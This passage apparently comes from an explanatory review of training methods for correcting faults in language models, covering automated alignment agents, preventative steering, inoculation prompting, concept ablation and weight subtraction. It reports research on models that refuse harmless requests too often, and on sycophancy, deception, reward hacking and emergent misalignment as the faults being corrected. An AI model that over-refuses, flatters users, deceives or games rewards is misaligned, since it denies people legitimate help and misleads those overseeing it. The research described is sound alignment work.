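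A higher benchmark score didn't guarantee better conversations. The researchers also audited the methods with Petri, a tool in which one model invents a scenario, talks to the model under test, and passes the transcript to a judge. The main methods improved on the untrained models in nearly all these audits. In a separate sycophancy run that accepted only unusual methods, the best one closed 34% of the benchmark gap, compared with 23% in the ordinary run, but it did worse in the audit, where it barely beat the untrained model.

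### Side effects that the capability check let through

According to Anthropic's summary, the agents found fixes for all ten faults "without degrading capabilities". In the web version of the study, Chen and colleagues write more cautiously of "largely preserving" general capability, and the scores in the appendix support that wording.

All ten reported methods lowered the IFEval score, although the drops were too small for the capability check to detect. The methods for prompt injection, deception, jailbreaks, privacy and hallucination lowered it by 9.5 to 12.0 points. Chance is unlikely to explain all ten drops, which would happen about once in a thousand times if each score were equally likely to rise or fall. The true odds are less extreme because the tests share the same 200 prompts and some of the same models.

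The score on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, also fell by 10.0 points with the method for reward hacking and by 5.0 points with the one for social bias, but it held steady or rose for seven of the ten faults. The MMLU score held steady or rose for eight. These figures measure the effect of each method as a whole, so they don't show how much steering contributed to the drops.

Larger models showed a different side effect, which was refusing harmless requests. Chen and colleagues had agents train GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B against ten safety problems at once, and rejected any model that refused such requests more often than the original. These refusals accounted for 69 of the 73 rejections on GLM and contributed to 84 of the 90 on Qwen. The GLM version with the highest safety score closed 64.5% of the gap on sycophancy and delusion but refused too many harmless requests. The best version that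 passed closed only 16.7%. Without this check, the developer would have chosen the version that refused too often.

### A small dataset for an early Claude Opus 4.8

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct an early checkpoint (a version saved partway through training) of Claude Opus 4.8. The checkpoint had been through some supervised alignment training, but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment process. Sonnet could create training data but not propose new training methods.

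Sonnet tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples built from simple templates and public datasets, and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score. The released Opus 4.8 closes 72%.

Chen and colleagues caution that the audit covers only ten faults and is not a good measure of alignment overall. The 65% is also probably too high, because the same audit was used both to choose the best of many attempts and to score it. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. In its summary, Anthropic describes the solution as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure, but that procedure presumably has to address much more than these ten faults.

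The description of the winning data doesn't mention steering. The experiment suggests that a small synthetic dataset can substantially correct a production-grade model's behaviour, but it isn't evidence that developers steer the models they release or use steering to make training data for them.

### Adding the fault's vector during training

Steering can also guide training directly. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues proposed preventative steering for training data that might teach a model an unwanted trait. The developer adds the trait's vector during training and removes it afterwards. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the model then doesn't have to shift as far in that direction to fit the data.

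The vectors are averaged as in CAA, but the procedure starts from a written description of the trait. An automated pipeline turns the description into prompts that encourage or discourage the trait, then takes the difference between the two groups' average activations.

Adding a fault during training can prevent the model from learning it, as a simplified example with one number per activation shows. Let *w* be the amount of the trait that the weights produce and *c* the amount that the developer adds. Suppose the model fits the training data best when *w* + *c* = 3. Without steering, training moves *w* from 0 to 3, and the released model has the fault. If *c* is 3, the total is already 3, so *w* stays at 0 and removing the vector after training removes the fault. If *c* is 5, training moves *w* to −2, and the released model has less of the trait than it had before training.

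In *Follow up experiments on preventative steering*, a 2025 post, Chen and Arditi compared preventative steering with subtracting the vector after training. They taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts about events after its training data ended, using 20 questions and answers per fact. Learning unfamiliar facts also makes a model more likely to make things up, because it does not distinguish a new fact from an invention. Chen and Arditi therefore raised the steering coefficient for each method until hallucination returned to its original level, which took 2.0 for steering after training and 1.25 for preventative steering.

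| Model | Accuracy on the new facts |
|---|---|
| Before training | about 6% |
| After ordinary training | 93% |
| After ordinary training, with the vector subtracted | 37% |
| After training with preventative steering | 79% |

Subtracting the vector after training also lowered MMLU scores substantially, while preventative steering preserved them at every coefficient tested. This is probably because the weights can adapt to a vector that is present during training, while the training data keep the model's answers close to the intended ones. A vector subtracted later acts on weights that were not trained with it. But even preventative steering lowered the model's accuracy by 14 points on the facts it was supposed to learn.

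Preventative steering may also remove a fault that a model already has. When Chen and Arditi used it while training on correct medical answers, which don't encourage sycophancy, the sycophancy score fell from its original level to about zero, with a negligible effect on MMLU. This matches the case above in which *c* is larger than the data require. They measured only the traits and MMLU, so it is unclear whether the model still agreed with users who were right.

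### Effects on refusal

In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) looked for damage that MMLU would not show. They trained three models on data that induced sycophancy or hallucination, using steering coefficients from 0 to 3. MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points within any series, and the answers stayed coherent.

The table shows the results for sycophancy. Training without steering raised the trait scores to between 89% and 100%. HarmBench and XSTest both measure how often a model complies with harmful requests. The arrows show how results change from a steering coefficient of 0 to one of 3.

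| Model | Sycophancy at coefficient 3 | HarmBench | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.9% | 8.2% → 11.9% | 8.5% → 6.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 59.8% | 20% → 14% | slight rise |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 76.4% | 48% → 48% | 42% → 59% |

Refusal changed differently in each model, and no single benchmark would have shown this. On the larger Qwen model, HarmBench showed no effect, while compliance on XSTest rose by 17 points. Each figure comes from one training run, and Tang and colleagues give no confidence intervals, so the smaller changes may be noise.

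Steering with the hallucination vector lowered attack success on HarmBench by 39 to 85 percentage points, although the models still hallucinated heavily. This drop may mostly have reversed damage from the hallucination data, which had weakened refusal. Without steering, attack success was 61% to 91% with the hallucination data, compared with 8% to 48% with the sycophancy data.

Preventative steering suppressed the traits much less in Tang and colleagues' experiments than in Chen and Arditi's. One difference is that Tang and colleagues added the vector at a single layer, while Chen and Arditi added it at every layer. Stronger steering might remove more of the fault, but its effect on refusal would need a separate test.

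### Inoculation with a prompt or an adapter

Inoculation prompting applies the same idea as preventative steering, but with a written instruction instead of a vector. In the training prompts, the developer instructs the model to show the fault, then leaves that instruction out after training.

Samyani, Azarbal and colleagues (2026), in *Preventative steering has advantages over inoculation*, compared preventative steering with inoculation prompting as ways to limit sycophancy. They trained Gemma 2B on the kind of data that Africa and Mani used to induce sycophancy, in which the model confirms a user's correct solutions to maths problems. Preventative steering left less sycophancy and did not reduce the model's ability to solve the problems.

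A commenter on the post pointed out that the result depended on the prompts used to compute the vector. A vector from prompts close to the training data removed almost all the sycophancy, while one from more general prompts did worse than inoculation prompting. A developer who computes a vector from questions about capitals and uses it while training on medical advice might therefore get poor results.

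Inoculation can also hide a fault instead of removing it, because the model may learn to be sycophantic whenever an instruction resembles the one used in training. When Samyani and colleagues put the inoculation prompt back after training, the model trained with the vector was less sycophantic than the model trained without it.

*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan et al., 2026) compared methods more broadly, across nine training setups and five model families. In each setup, the data taught a wanted trait and an unwanted one together, such as writing in capitals and sycophancy. Including a wanted trait made it possible to distinguish methods that blocked only the unwanted trait from those that stopped the model from learning at all. Of the four existing methods, preventative steering and inoculation prompting best balanced learning the wanted trait with avoiding the unwanted one. CAFT and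 a KL penalty did worse on average.

The paper's own method replaces the vector with a LoRA adapter. The developer trains this adapter only on examples of the fault, keeps it attached but frozen while a second adapter learns the task, and then discards it. In general, the methods that suppressed more of the unwanted trait also kept less of the wanted one. On average, versions of the adapter method balanced the two better than preventative steering did, but the confidence intervals are too wide to tell how much better.

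### Removing a concept during training

Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning (CAFT) removes unwanted directions during training, whereas preventative steering adds them. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer finds directions that stand for concepts the model shouldn't use, removes them from the activations throughout training, and then runs the trained model normally. The developer removes each direction with the same subtraction that can be used on a running model.

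In the one-number example, deleting the direction keeps *s* at zero whatever the weights produce. Changing *w* can't lower the loss, so minimising the loss doesn't change *w*. Adding a direction and deleting it can therefore have similar results. With preventative steering, the added direction supplies the trait, so the weights don't have to change to produce it. With CAFT, producing the trait wouldn't lower the loss.

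To find the directions, the researchers first fine-tuned the model in the ordinary way. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the main directions in which the activations changed, or a sparse autoencoder. They read texts that strongly activated each direction and chose the directions that represented unwanted concepts, such as crime, violence or secrecy. They needed no examples of the fault they wanted to prevent.

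The main test of CAFT was on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow bad behaviour also becomes harmful in other areas. After ordinary training on insecure code, two models also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. CAFT reduced these answers about tenfold overall, while the models still learned to write insecure code. When CAFT used principal components, the reduction was 18-fold for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and sixfold for Mistral-Small-24B.

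CAFT could reduce misalignment just by making the model learn less from the data, so kh4dien and colleagues compared it with training on fewer examples. Among models that wrote insecure code at the same rate, those trained with CAFT were much less misaligned. Deleting random directions or the most prominent ones also worked less well than deleting the directions the researchers had picked.

CAFT also reduced reliance on spurious features. In one task, the model had to choose the pronoun that fitted a sentence grammatically, but in every training example the correct pronoun also matched a stereotype about the person's profession. In another, each prompt contained two questions, and the model had to learn which to ignore. When the spurious pattern was reversed after training, accuracy in some cases was near 0% with ordinary training and near 100% with CAFT.

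This problem is harder than the one Moya and colleagues solved with ties, because the training data contained no exceptions to the spurious pattern and the researchers added none. A developer could in principle delete directions for length or warmth while training on contrastive pairs. However, kh4dien and colleagues didn't test preference training, and CAFT failed on one task because they couldn't separate two closely related grammatical concepts. Justified and unjustified agreement could be just as hard to separate.

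The model may also learn another way to represent a concept after the developer deletes its known directions, or it may learn a different fault that nobody anticipated. For emergent misalignment, kh4dien and colleagues expect examples of good behaviour, when available, to work better than CAFT. Such examples are usually available for factual sycophancy, so CAFT is more useful there as a supplement to good pairs than as a replacement.

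### Subtracting the weights of two trained models

Fierro and Roger described a way to apply the idea behind CAA to weights in 2025. The developer uses SFT to train one copy of the model on the corrected answers and another copy on the wrong ones. If *θ*<sub>0</sub> stands for the original weights and *θ<sub>w</sub>* and *θ<sub>l</sub>* for those of the two copies, the corrected model is

$$\theta' = \theta_0 + k\,(\theta_w - \theta_l)$$

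where the number *k* sets the strength. Suppose one weight starts at 1.0, rises to 1.5 in the copy trained on corrected answers, and rises to 1.3 in the other. Both copies have learned something in common, perhaps to give short answers about capital cities, and that part cancels. The difference is 0.2, so with *k* at 1 the new weight is 1.2. Some of the forgetting caused by training may cancel in the same way, if both copies forget the same things.

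Differences between the two sides do not cancel. After one small training step on a single pair, with step size *η*, the difference between the copies is

$$\theta_w - \theta_l = \eta\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)$$

The first DPO step points in exactly the same direction as weight subtraction. If the corrected answers are consistently longer, weight subtraction will therefore pick up a preference for length, as DPO and CAA can. DPO and weight subtraction diverge as training continues, because each SFT copy keeps imitating its own set of answers, while DPO gives less weight to pairs on which the model has already shifted towards the corrected answer.

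The result is also more flexible than a steering vector. If Δ is the change in one of the model's matrices *W*, the new output is

$$(W + k\Delta)h = Wh + k\,\Delta h$$

The added term depends on the activation *h*, so it could act strongly when the user states a false belief and weakly when the user asks for a poem. The formula doesn't guarantee this, so a developer has to test each value of *k* for side effects, as with a steering coefficient.

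Developers often train a model again after correcting it, which could undo the correction. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) examines this for steering built into the weights, using five models and two target behaviours. The changes to the weights persisted through ordinary fine-tuning, even in runs where the model returned to its old behaviour. The old behaviour was more likely to return when the new training pushed harder against the correction. Developers should therefore measure sycophancy again after each later round of training, not just check that the edit is still in the weights.
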